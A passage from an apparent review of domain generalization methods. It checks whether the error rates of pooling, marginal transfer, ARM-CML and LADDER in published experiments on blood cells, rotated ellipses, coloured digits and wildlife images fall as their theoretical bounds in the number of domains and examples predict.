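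These gains might also have been smaller against a more stable pooled model. Over five training runs, pooling's accuracy on the wildlife pictures had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, compared with 1.0 for ARM-CML and 1.8 for LADDER.

### Do the errors fall as the bounds predict?

All these experiments test whether domain information helps. Testing a rate requires varying both N and n over a wide range on a problem whose lowest possible risk is known, because otherwise one can't tell how much of the error would remain with unlimited data.

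The blood-cell experiment varies both the number of source donors (N) and the number of cells per donor (n), but it meets neither of the other requirements. Between 5 and 20 donors, 1/√N only halves, from 0.45 to 0.22, and the lowest possible error is unknown. Blanchard and colleagues found that additional cells hardly mattered beyond about 1,000 per donor, which they describe as qualitatively in line with their theory. The agreement is loose, because their rule of thumb that n need only match N, taken literally, would put the levelling-off at 20 cells per donor or fewer. The rule ignores constants, which evidently matter here.

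The rotated ellipses are better suited to the purpose because their lowest possible error is zero, so all of the error is excess error. With 256 points per domain, using 16 times as many domains divided the error of marginal transfer by 18. The error therefore fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of domains; a 1/√N decline would have divided it by only 4. This does not contradict the bounds, which are upper limits for every meta-distribution and apply to the hinge loss, not the share of wrong labels.

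N and n also interacted on the ellipses. Going from 16 to 256 domains lowered the error by 4.3 points with 8 examples per domain and by 22.5 points with 256 examples per domain. The gap bound doesn't capture this interaction because it is a sum of one term in N and one in n, so adding domains lowers it by the same amount for every n.

The best possible accuracy is also known for the coloured digits of Wang, Wu and Zhang, which allows a similar calculation for pooling. Pooling fell short of it by 8.0 points with 4 source domains, 2.7 with 10 and 0.6 with 192. The shortfall shrank slightly faster than 1/N from 4 to 10 domains, and about like 1/√N from 10 to 192. Three measurements cannot establish a rate, but the later decline has the same order as their lower bound.

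Jiang and colleagues prove that LADDER's excess risk is at most the square of a sum, up to constants. One term is the error in fitting the source classifiers. Another is the distance between the target and the most similar source domains, which shrinks like (K/N)^(1/d) if LADDER uses the K nearest of N domains and domain styles vary in d ways. Their main simulation always uses nine source domains with 1,000 examples each, so it does not test how the error depends on the number of domains or the number of examples per domain.

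The remaining terms come from estimating each domain's style distribution. LADDER measures distances between these distributions by optimal transport, and estimates of these distances become inaccurate in high dimensions. The simulation has eight style features, so the term for a target sample of size n is n^(−1/8). This is 0.42 for 1,000 examples, and halving it takes 256 times as many examples. By contrast, the error bound for a kernel mean embedding does not depend on the number of features.
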